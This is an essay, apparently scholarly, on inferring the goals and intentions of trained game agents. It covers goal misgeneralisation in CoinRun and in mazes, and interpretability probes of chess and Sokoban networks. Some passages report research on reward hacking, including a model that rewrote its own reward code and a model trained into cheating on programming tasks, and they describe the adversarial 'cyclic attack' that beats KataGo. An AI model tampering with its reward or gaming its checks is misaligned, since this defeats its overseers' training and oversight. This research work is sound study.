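*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's intentions using only observations of its play, without access to its inner workings or reward. An observer sorts the situations into types and counts how often each action follows each type and where it leads. These counts form a policy graph, a network of situation types. The observer then proposes a "desire", meaning an action in a certain kind of situation, such as delivering soup when standing at the counter with a full dish. The agent's intention to fulfil the desire is the probability that it will do so from its current situation. The observer ignores intentions below a chosen commitment threshold.

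Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this method on *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Only deliveries earned points. After watching 1,500 games per policy graph, they found that in a cramped kitchen the two agents had divided the work, with one mainly filling the pot and the other mainly serving. So the method can find an intermediate goal that the agent was never rewarded for.

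In one common situation, an agent stood at a finished pot holding a dish. The probability that it would serve the soup was 50.5%, just above the 50% threshold for attributing an intention. In the other cases it left the serving to its partner, which tended to get stuck holding a dish. An observer using a 60% threshold would have said that the agent did not intend to serve.

The measure also departs from ordinary usage when an agent has to wait. In a second kitchen, one agent depended on its partner to pass onions over a counter and spent about 80% of its time waiting for them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues hold that an agent cannot behave intentionally while its desire is out of reach. But a human cook waiting for onions still intends to make soup, which is the kind of intention for the future that Bratman had in mind.

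In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a goal predicts an agent's actions. For each achievable level of success at the goal, they find the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. They then keep the policy that best predicts the agent's actual choices. The better it predicts them, the more goal-directed the agent is with respect to that goal.

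This nearly turns Dennett's argument about real patterns into a measurement, because the better a goal predicts the moves, the fewer bits it takes to record them.

The boat race shows a limitation of all three measures, which rate the crashes as highly as the targets because looping makes both certain and finishing avoids both. The boat therefore has an intention quotient of 1 for crashing, an observer with a policy graph predicts the crashes with certainty, and the goal of crashing predicts the boat's choice of route perfectly. Distinguishing the side effect from the aim would require another race in which the boat could hit the targets without crashing, or a guarantee of the kind that Ward and colleagues use.

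### Intentions that span several moves

*Checking Agent Intentions in Games* presents a logic-based method that takes a description of a game, a position and the agent's action, and checks whether the agent acted with the intention of making some statement true in the next state of the game. Its notion of intention respects Bratman's principle that it is irrational to intend something one believes one will not do, but not irrational to intend it while unsure of success. The restriction to the next state is severe in chess. A single check of the knight sacrifice on g6 could cover the knight's arrival there but not the mate on h4 that is the point of the move.

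An older logic, by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, covers a longer stretch of an agent's future. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe it, an agent intends a goal roughly if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will achieve the goal, and the definition has to ensure that the agent stays committed to the plan. But the logic does not represent utilities or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so it cannot express the comparison between looping and finishing on which the boat's intentions depend.

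Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to a single decision and leave sequences of decisions to future work. They can still apply it to a whole game by treating the choice of a policy as the single decision. They say this also meets Ashton's requirement of commitment, because the policy settles the agent's later decisions in advance.

That is a weak form of commitment. A reactive chess network with frozen weights has a fixed reply to every position, yet the chess players that Ruoss and colleagues built still drifted from one winning plan to another. Alternatively, one can treat a single move as the decision and the rest of the game as part of the environment. The definition then covers what the program intends by the knight move to g6, but the program's own rook move to h4 becomes an event to predict, like the opponent's reply.

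## Experiments that change the game to find out what the agent was aiming at

To apply a definition of intention to a trained network, an experimenter usually has to change the game. If two goals lead to the same moves in every training game, the agent's record fits both. The experimenter looks for a situation where the goals require different moves, puts the agent in it without further training, and watches what it does.

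The test fails if the change leaves the agent unable to play. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) turned one agent's view of its world upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map, so its behaviour there is not evidence of its goal. They say a goal has misgeneralised only if the agent still has the abilities needed to do what the designers wanted, but does something else well.

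### Rats that go on pressing

Animal psychologists had the same problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever and gets food may be pressing to get the food, or out of a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes a procedure called outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams, Anthony Dickinson and others began using in the 1980s to separate these explanations. After the rat has learned to press, the experimenters pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. If the rat then stops pressing the lever, it was pressing to get the food, and if it continues, it was pressing out of habit.

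The test works best if the lever delivers nothing, since a rat that received the food again could learn during the test to stop pressing. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version. Before the test, mice had 45 minutes to drink either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. After limited training, they pressed less if they had just drunk the flavour they had earned. They drank similar amounts of both, so fullness alone does not explain the difference.

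Repetition can turn actions into habits, as the review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains. But a failed test doesn't always mean that repetition has formed a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats trained for two, eight or 31 sessions kept pressing a lever for devalued food, while those trained for 16 pressed less. The rats with only two or eight sessions also didn't prefer the lever they had been trained on to an unfamiliar one, so they probably had not yet learned what the lever was for.

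A devaluation test for a program changes what an outcome is worth without retraining the program. A program that searches with an explicit score can pass, as the chess program did when it dropped its knight sacrifice after the penalty for losing was raised. A frozen reactive network normally cannot pass, because its input does not include the value of a win. It would keep giving checkmate after its designers had decided that checkmate loses, so by the psychologists' standard all its moves are habits, however varied they look.

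Experimenters who study such networks therefore tend to change something in the network's input, such as the position of a coin. This can show which feature of the game guides the agent, but it does not show that the agent would act differently if the outcome lost its value.

### A coin in the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. The agent was a reactive network that saw only the screen. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

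For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and got to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

A success rate is hard to interpret here, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

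Levels in which the agent misses the coin are more informative than those in which it gets it. Suppose an agent heading for the end of the level picks up the coin 55% of the time, and an equally skilled agent looking for the coin would get it 95% of the time (the second figure is invented). A level in which the agent gets the coin then favours the coin-seeking explanation by only 95 to 55, or about 1.7 to 1. A level in which it misses the coin favours the explanation that it was heading for the end by 45 to 5, or 9 to 1, and three such levels favour that explanation by 729 to 1.

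Shah and colleagues tested the coin's influence more directly by making it invisible. Over ten training runs, with 1,000 games for each, the agents earned almost exactly as much as when they could see it. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have. Seeing the coin therefore had little influence, if any.

Small changes in training altered the result. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, Langosco and colleagues' agents did much better at test. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agents then went for coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used a method that derives two candidate rewards from the new levels, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person chose between them once, by picking one of two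 pictures. After retraining on the chosen reward, the agent got 71.70% of the coins. The method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check this result, but it shows how little information the original training lacked.

### Moving right or reaching the wall

When the agent goes to the end of a level, it might be aiming to reach the wall there or just to keep moving right. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

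The network also produced a value estimate, which the training procedure used to improve the policy, but the estimate and the policy favoured different outcomes. On 950 screens from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. In a typical level with the passable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent kept going.

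The policy and the value estimate were trained together on the same correct reward, but neither tracked the coin. Since only the policy chose the moves, "move right" is the better prediction of what this agent does. But if an engineer used the same value estimate to guide a search, as AlphaGo does, the program would probably stop at the wall. A description of the agent's goal therefore has to specify which parts of the network control its moves.

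An agent that ignores the coin might also have no goal at all. To test for this, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path. One is that it came from an "agent" pursuing some reward, and the other that it came from a "device", which merely follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes. The probability of a path τ under the agent explanation is

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

The sum runs over all candidate rewards R, and η(R) is how plausible each one was beforehand. The device explanation uses the same calculation with fixed rules in place of rewards. On a 20-by-20 grid, the probability that an agent produced the path was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a familiar route.

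Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths to illustrate the two kinds of failure. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger games, and they did not apply it to the CoinRun network. This network seems to pursue a goal because it plays competently in level after level, much as Bennett's unity condition would require.

### Did the agent intend to get the coin?

Ward and colleagues define intention behaviourally, by whether an agent changes its policy once an outcome is guaranteed. They conclude that the original CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, but that an agent trained with coins in varied places did. They say that when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin directly in front of the original agent, it carried on to the end of the level.

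The CoinRun paper reports only tests with randomly placed coins. The trial that Ward and colleagues describe would not distinguish the two agents anyway, because an agent that runs to the right and an agent that wants the coin would both touch a coin directly in front of them, which ends the level.

Moving the coin also differs from guaranteeing that the agent gets it. To guarantee that, an experimenter would have to credit the agent with the coin at the start and let the level continue. As with the boat and its targets, a frozen network might not detect the credit.

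The experiments support a weaker version of the conclusion. The coin's position affects the retrained agent's route but hardly affects the original agent's. On List's account of causes as difference-makers, the coin's position therefore helps to explain only the retrained agent's behaviour. This gives us good reason to deny that the original agent went right in order to get the coin. It also gives us some reason to say that the retrained agent moves in order to get it, though nobody has tested what that agent does once it no longer needs the coin.

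### Yellow gems, keys and shields

The same researchers trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. This behaviour was harder to correct than the behaviour in CoinRun. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

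In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Colour evidently guided it more than shape did. But the training reward had never distinguished yellow things from lines, so whether the choice was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects.

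A third game tested whether an agent can come to pursue a means for its own sake. The agent collected keys and used each one to open a chest, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test the ratio was reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

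The most telling detail is that the agent pursued pictures of keys it already had. An agent that overestimated how many keys it needed would collect too many, but it would have no use for these pictures. The agent may have mistaken the pictures for more keys, but then it was still pursuing keys when it should have been opening chests. Either way, keys guided its behaviour after they had stopped helping it open chests, which was what training had rewarded.

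Collecting extra keys also reduces the agent's discounted reward only slightly. Its training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 50-step detour lowers the present value of a later chest by only about 5% (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

Shah and colleagues obtained a less extreme result with an agent that collected apples while monsters chased it. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for each monster it met. A shield earned no points but destroyed the next monster the agent met. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting too many shields in 200-step games after the monsters had gone, though they still collected some apples. Agents trained on 100-step games stopped seeking shields once the monsters were dead.

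The agent was drawn to shields partly as protection and partly for their own sake, so this result fits neither "it wants shields" nor "it wants shields only as protection". In ordinary cases of intention, such as Anscombe's man at the pump, we expect a person to have one or the other in mind.

Shah and colleagues can avoid the question, because by a "goal" they mean only a task that the agent's behaviour performs well, and they explicitly require neither an internal representation nor a desire. One of their examples shows how far this departs from ordinary speech. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked the user for the values of two unknown letters in a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. They describe its misgeneralised goal as asking at least one question before answering, though a psychologist might as easily call this a habit.

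### Breakout, Pong and easier games

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall, which lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. Observers took this as a sign that the agents aim for a tunnel. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, seemed to support this interpretation because it highlighted the tunnel.

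*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tests this interpretation by moving the tunnel sideways. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the map should have lit up the tunnel in its new place, but the pattern disappeared. Neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and the paddle explained the original bright patch. This weakens the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it does not prove that the agent has no such aim, since the altered screen may have been too unfamiliar for the network to respond normally.

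Breakout agents have trouble with unfamiliar screens. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), an agent that scored over 400 on the ordinary game scored at most 3 on variants with the same rules of motion. *Schema Networks* (2017) finds that a standard agent adapts much worse than the paper's own system, which learns what causes what, to changes such as moving the paddle up a few pixels or adding a wall in the middle. It concludes that its own system deliberately tries to make the ball hit bricks. The scores alone cannot show that the two systems differ in this way, because a standard agent with the same aim would also fail if it could no longer tell where the paddle was.

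Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, try to meet this difficulty by making games easier. They change values in the game's memory so that, for example, the traffic stands still while a chicken crosses the road. They argue that an agent that does worse at an easier game had learned to take the right actions for the wrong reasons. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and a changed version. They did better on the changed version in 13 games, slightly worse in one and clearly worse in another. The agents had trained for 200 million frames. IMPALA, the best of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on the changed version in 10 of the 15 games.

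The figure of 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents fail at easier versions of a game, because the researchers chose these variants partly for how badly most agents did on them. IMPALA also stayed above the human expert level on average across a wider set of variants. Agents given a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped better with colour changes, but most changes to the gameplay still hurt their performance.

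An agent may do worse in a changed game for reasons unrelated to its goal, as happens in Pong. In the standard game, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, and trained agents learn to use the paddle's position to work out where the ball is. When Blüml and colleagues made the computer's paddle stand still after returning the ball, the agents played worse, although the ball was as visible as before.

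*HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the altered games, treats such shortcuts as goal misgeneralisation. But a player who watches the wrong paddle may still be trying to return the ball, just as a sailor who steers by a lighthouse will miss the harbour if someone moves the light, despite trying to reach it. In Davidson's terms, the shortcut affects the agent's counterpart of a belief about where the ball is, while the CoinRun agent's error affects its counterpart of a desire. The Pong experiment shows which information the agent uses but does not establish what it is aiming at.

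### How weak play beat KataGo

Even a very strong player can make moves that nobody would predict by assuming it plays well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. In the main method, called a cyclic attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it while KataGo fails to respond to the danger.

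KataGo's developer then trained it on examples of the attack. The table gives the original attacker's results before and after this training. "Visits" are roughly the number of continuations that KataGo examines before choosing a move.

| KataGo's training | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Before it saw the attack | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Before it saw the attack | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
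| After it saw the attack | 1 | 118 of 2,000 |
| After it saw the attack | 600 | 0 of 400 |

With some further training, the attacker also beat the updated KataGo, including in a game where KataGo used 100,000 visits per move. The ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. In February 2024 the developer added positions from newer attacks to KataGo's training. But according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker with a larger, oblong ring still won 56% of its games against a later network that used 65,536 visits.

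An observer who took Dennett's intentional stance and used their own knowledge of Go to work out the best move would expect KataGo to save the ring, and would be wrong in game after game. KataGo probably loses the stones because it misjudges the position and thinks the ring is safe, not because it wants to lose them.

The effect of search supports this explanation. The attackers win less often when KataGo looks at more continuations, as one would expect if KataGo loses because it mispredicts what will happen. More foresight would not help an agent with the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that plans with a biased picture of what is valuable may pursue the wrong goal even more effectively when its predictions improve. Adding search can therefore help distinguish a mistaken player from one with a different aim, at least in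 agents that can search.

### Whether agents aim at reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent need not represent reward, let alone want it. He says the training procedure uses reward to strengthen the computations that led to an action. His argument counts against the suspicion that all these agents want reward and merely choose poor ways to get it.

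Training used the results of games to adjust AlphaGo's policy network, but the network never received those results as input. Turner argues that a network will start aiming at reward only if thoughts about reward occur in it and lead to rewarded actions, so that training can strengthen them. The CoinRun agent didn't need such thoughts, because moving right was enough to earn reward during training.

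The reply concerns agents that can represent their own score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, can be seen as a form of goal misgeneralisation. The reasoning is the same as for the coin and the wall. In training, doing the task and getting the reward go together, so an agent that has learned to pursue the reward looks just like one that has learned to do the task. Pursuing the reward even has an advantage over other mistaken goals, because no training example can count against it. If the score contains an error, an agent that follows the score will do better in training than one that does what the designers wanted.

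However, seeing the reward is not enough to produce this aim, as an agent in Shah and colleagues' paper shows. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and its input included its past rewards. During training, a guide visited the spheres in the right order. When the researchers replaced this guide with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though the rewards in its input showed that following was a mistake.

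This is the closest of these experiments to the devaluation test. Following the guide now lost the agent reward instead of earning it, but the agent kept following. This is strong evidence against the claim that this agent was pursuing reward. It is weaker evidence about agents for which paying attention to the score was useful during training.

Language models provide some evidence for the other side. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks whose scores it could raise dishonestly, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The model had not practised this, but in well under 1% of trials it rewrote the code to give itself a higher reward, so a tendency to raise the score had carried over to a new method. The experiment cannot show whether the model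 wanted reward or had learned to satisfy whatever checks its work.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 experiment by Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner, supports Turner's emphasis on the computations behind an action. They encouraged a model to cheat on programming tasks, discarded every answer in which it did, and trained it on the honest ones without the encouragement. The model still became more likely to cheat. Its honest answers contained reasoning about cheating, and training strengthened that reasoning along with the answers. The score of the final answer therefore did not determine what the model learned to pursue.

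Turner's argument and the reply are compatible, since the first shows that reward need not become an agent's aim and the second gives a reason why it sometimes might. A test that would catch an agent aiming at reward itself is hard to design. Suppose a designer adds to CoinRun a score display and a switch that raises the score without the coin. An agent that has never met the switch may ignore it because it doesn't know what the switch does. If the designer teaches the agent about the switch by rewarding it for pressing, the switch becomes another rewarded object, like the coin, and an agent that wants to press switches will behave exactly like one that wants reward.

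## Studies of planning and goals inside game-playing networks

Experimenters can't tell two aims apart by changing the game if both aims call for the same moves in every game they build. Looking inside the network may help, because researchers can record all of its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a position to a move. They can also change some activations partway through and let the network finish the computation.

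A finding about planning inside a network bears on intention if it shows three things. First, some internal state represents a future outcome, such as a rook on h4. Second, the network's move depends on that state, which is the difference-making test applied inside the network. Third, when researchers change the state to represent a different outcome, the network chooses a move that suits the new outcome. The third condition matters because damaging the network can also change its move, but is unlikely to produce one that suits the outcome the researchers chose.

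### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read specific information out of a network's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Suppose a network has two activations for a square, 1.5 and 1, and the probe has learned the weights (1, 0) for "the box here will go left" and (0, 1) for "the box here will go right". The sums are 1.5 and 1, so the probe predicts left. Researchers train the probe on positions where they know what happened later, then test it on new ones.

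A probe might succeed by computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To check, researchers train the same kind of probe on the bare board, or on an untrained network with random weights. If the original probe does much better, the trained network has made the information easy to read, but the network may not use that information. A probe could probably predict the early queen moves of the program in Dennett's anecdote, although the program had no aim of bringing its queen out early.

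Interventions test whether the network uses the information. Ablation sets chosen activations to zero, and activation patching replaces them with activations from another position. Steering pushes them towards a chosen content, for example by adding the probe's own weights. In the example above, adding (0, 1) changes the activations from (1.5, 1) to (1.5, 2). The probe's output is now "right", and the researchers check whether the box goes right. Ablation can show only that the move depends on the activations, while steering can also show that the move follows the content they represent.

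### A rook move two turns ahead

Jenner and colleagues used probes, patching and ablation on Leela's network, which stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not, including the knight sacrifice on g6.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that altered the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that simple rules about the position would mostly fail to detect them. They then copied the activations for one square, in one layer of the strong network, from the altered position into the original.

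The square where the player's next move would land was unusually important. In the sacrifice, this is h4, where the rook will give mate. Patching the next move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered them by an average of only 0.55.

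Information about h4 also has to reach g6, where it can affect the knight move. Networks like Leela's pass information between squares through attention heads, each of which has a grid of weights that set how much each square receives from each other square. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the weight for that transfer to zero, leaving the other roughly 1.5 million such weights in the network alone. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5.

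Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers took the square where a piece would later land and blocked information from leaving it through that piece's heads. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to compute, for example, how a rook would move from a square that no rook occupies yet.

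A probe could also predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. These results support attributing to the network a sub-goal one turn beyond the present move. In the sacrifice, that sub-goal is mate, so it is also the win. The results satisfy the third condition only in part, because Jenner and colleagues measured how much less likely the correct move became but did not test whether a different planned rook move would have led to a different first move.

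They do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Their selection favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker in the rest. They also examined only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network processes alternative lines, though how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke the computation into simpler parts and also found several tactical considerations running in parallel.

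This version of Leela's network learned by copying the choices of a search that an earlier network had guided. Butlin's condition on training history would therefore exclude it as an imitator, even though it looks ahead.

### Routes for boxes

The evidence is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no model of what its actions would do. Unlike Leela's network, it has a memory that lasts from one step to the next, and it performs three rounds of computation before each step.

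Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction (if any) in which a box will next leave it and the direction (if any) from which the agent will next enter it. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. These probes performed far better than probes given the board itself.

The answers, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The arrows also became more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation.

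To test whether the arrows guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They steered the activations so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the arrows at the start of the long route pointed along it. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, with the result for random steering of similar strength in brackets.

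| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box's path | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

This meets all three conditions for a sub-goal many moves ahead. The network represents a route, its moves depend on that route, and when researchers write in a different one, the agent usually follows it. The researchers built these levels for the purpose, but in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar plans in standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing a box's direction in the activations changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked.

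*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, explains how the routes form. The researchers found that particular sets of activations, called path channels, each stand for movement in one direction. The network's weights extend a path square by square from both ends. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last steps. Where two paths leave a box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains. The researchers found the same mechanism in four more networks they had trained separately.

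Their account also shows that the strength of a path in these channels does not depend on its length, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for every step and generally takes the shorter of two routes. The agent favours the shorter route because it connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer one. Saying that the agent "wants to save steps" therefore misdescribes what produces the behaviour, as the remark about the early queen did.

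Taufeeque and Tucker's team conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. There is good evidence that it has the goal of getting boxes onto targets, but the evidence doesn't show that it separately represents finishing the level, for which the agent gets 10 points. It may not need to, since representing four routes that together solve the level may be enough.

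### Moving the cheese inside the network

Behavioural tests in the maze game suggested that an agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner would go to the corner rather than the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a version of this agent trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a five-by-five region in that corner. They looked at about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner.

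The agent went to the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, so its failures were not random. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for walking distance. It thus seems to have two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

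The researchers found that 11 of the 128 grids of activations halfway through the network were active where the cheese was. They replaced these grids with ones from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

The researchers then raised one of 32,768 activations, at a location they chose. The agent often ignored the real cheese and headed for that location, though this did not work for every location. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

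Mini and colleagues call these activations goal representations. One could equally call them the agent's counterpart of a belief about where the cheese is, because editing them changes the cheese's represented location without making the agent seek anything else. The experiment shows that the agent tends to go wherever these activations place the cheese. This supports attributing the game's highest-level goal to the agent, since reaching the cheese earns the reward. It doesn't show that the agent plans a route, because an agent could follow such a signal one step at a time.

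### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes probing every layer of its network for a wide range of human chess concepts at many stages of training. The results show which concepts the network had learned, when, and in which layers. For instance, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the bishop pair (having both bishops) shows up most clearly late in training and in the middle to late layers.

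Having both bishops is a fact about the present position. A network that represents this fact has something like a belief. It might value the bishops as a sign of a coming win, but the probe does not reveal an outcome that the network is trying to bring about. These findings therefore do not support attributing intentions at any particular level, whether the next move, a sub-goal or the win. The probed concepts also only partly reconstructed AlphaZero's knowledge.

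AlphaZero may also use concepts that have no human name. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports a method for extracting new concepts from the network, which the researchers then taught to four leading grandmasters. If a program's sub-goals involve such concepts, an observer may describe its plan wrongly because no familiar phrase fits.

### Strong chess without search

The opposing view is that these networks are large collections of learned rules of thumb. A chess player could learn to recognise by their shape on the board certain knight forks that usually work, without considering what happens next. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes its networks in this way, as playing well because they associate patterns on the board with good moves, without searching or comparing future positions.

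Ruoss and colleagues tested how well chess networks can play without explicit search. Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It can't have memorised the answers to the 10,000 test puzzles, because only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in its training data. The table compares it with two programs that the researchers tested both with and without search.

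| Player | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with 400 simulated lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 95.4% | Not applicable |
| AlphaZero's policy network | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy network | 88.6% | 99.6% |

These results don't show whether the networks use rules of thumb or planning, because "without search" describes only the program around the network. The networks learned to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish, which does search, and looking ahead internally might be a good way to match it. Jenner and colleagues raise this possibility. The design establishes only what happens at the top level, where the program chooses the move for which the network predicts the highest chance of winning. It doesn't show whether the network has sub-goals.

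Behaviour that looks far-sighted is not enough to show that a network plans. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) picks a pawn move that traps an enemy rook, without using search. It may have calculated that the rook cannot escape, or it may have learned to recognise trapped rooks.

A rule of thumb general enough to explain the findings about Leela is hard to distinguish from looking one turn ahead. Activity on h4 might mark only the present fact that a rook there would attack the king, and a rule such as "sacrifice on g6 when a rook can reach h4" would explain why information passes between the two squares. But a rule that specific would not explain why the same attention head connects different pairs of squares in thousands of puzzles, or why the heads that matter change with the piece that will move.

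Networks can also contain both. Litman's *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports that a single attention head in Maia-3, a small chess network, helps to suppress aimless knight moves, which is a clear example of a rule of thumb. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of Leela's network would have chosen if the later layers had contributed nothing. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the early layers favoured queen moves and then captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and only the final output favoured the correct knight sacrifice.

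### Plans that the network does not carry out

Sandmann and colleagues also found the reverse, puzzles where a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them, and still found look-ahead. The landing square of the later move mattered, cutting the same single attention weight made the correct move less likely, and a probe identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

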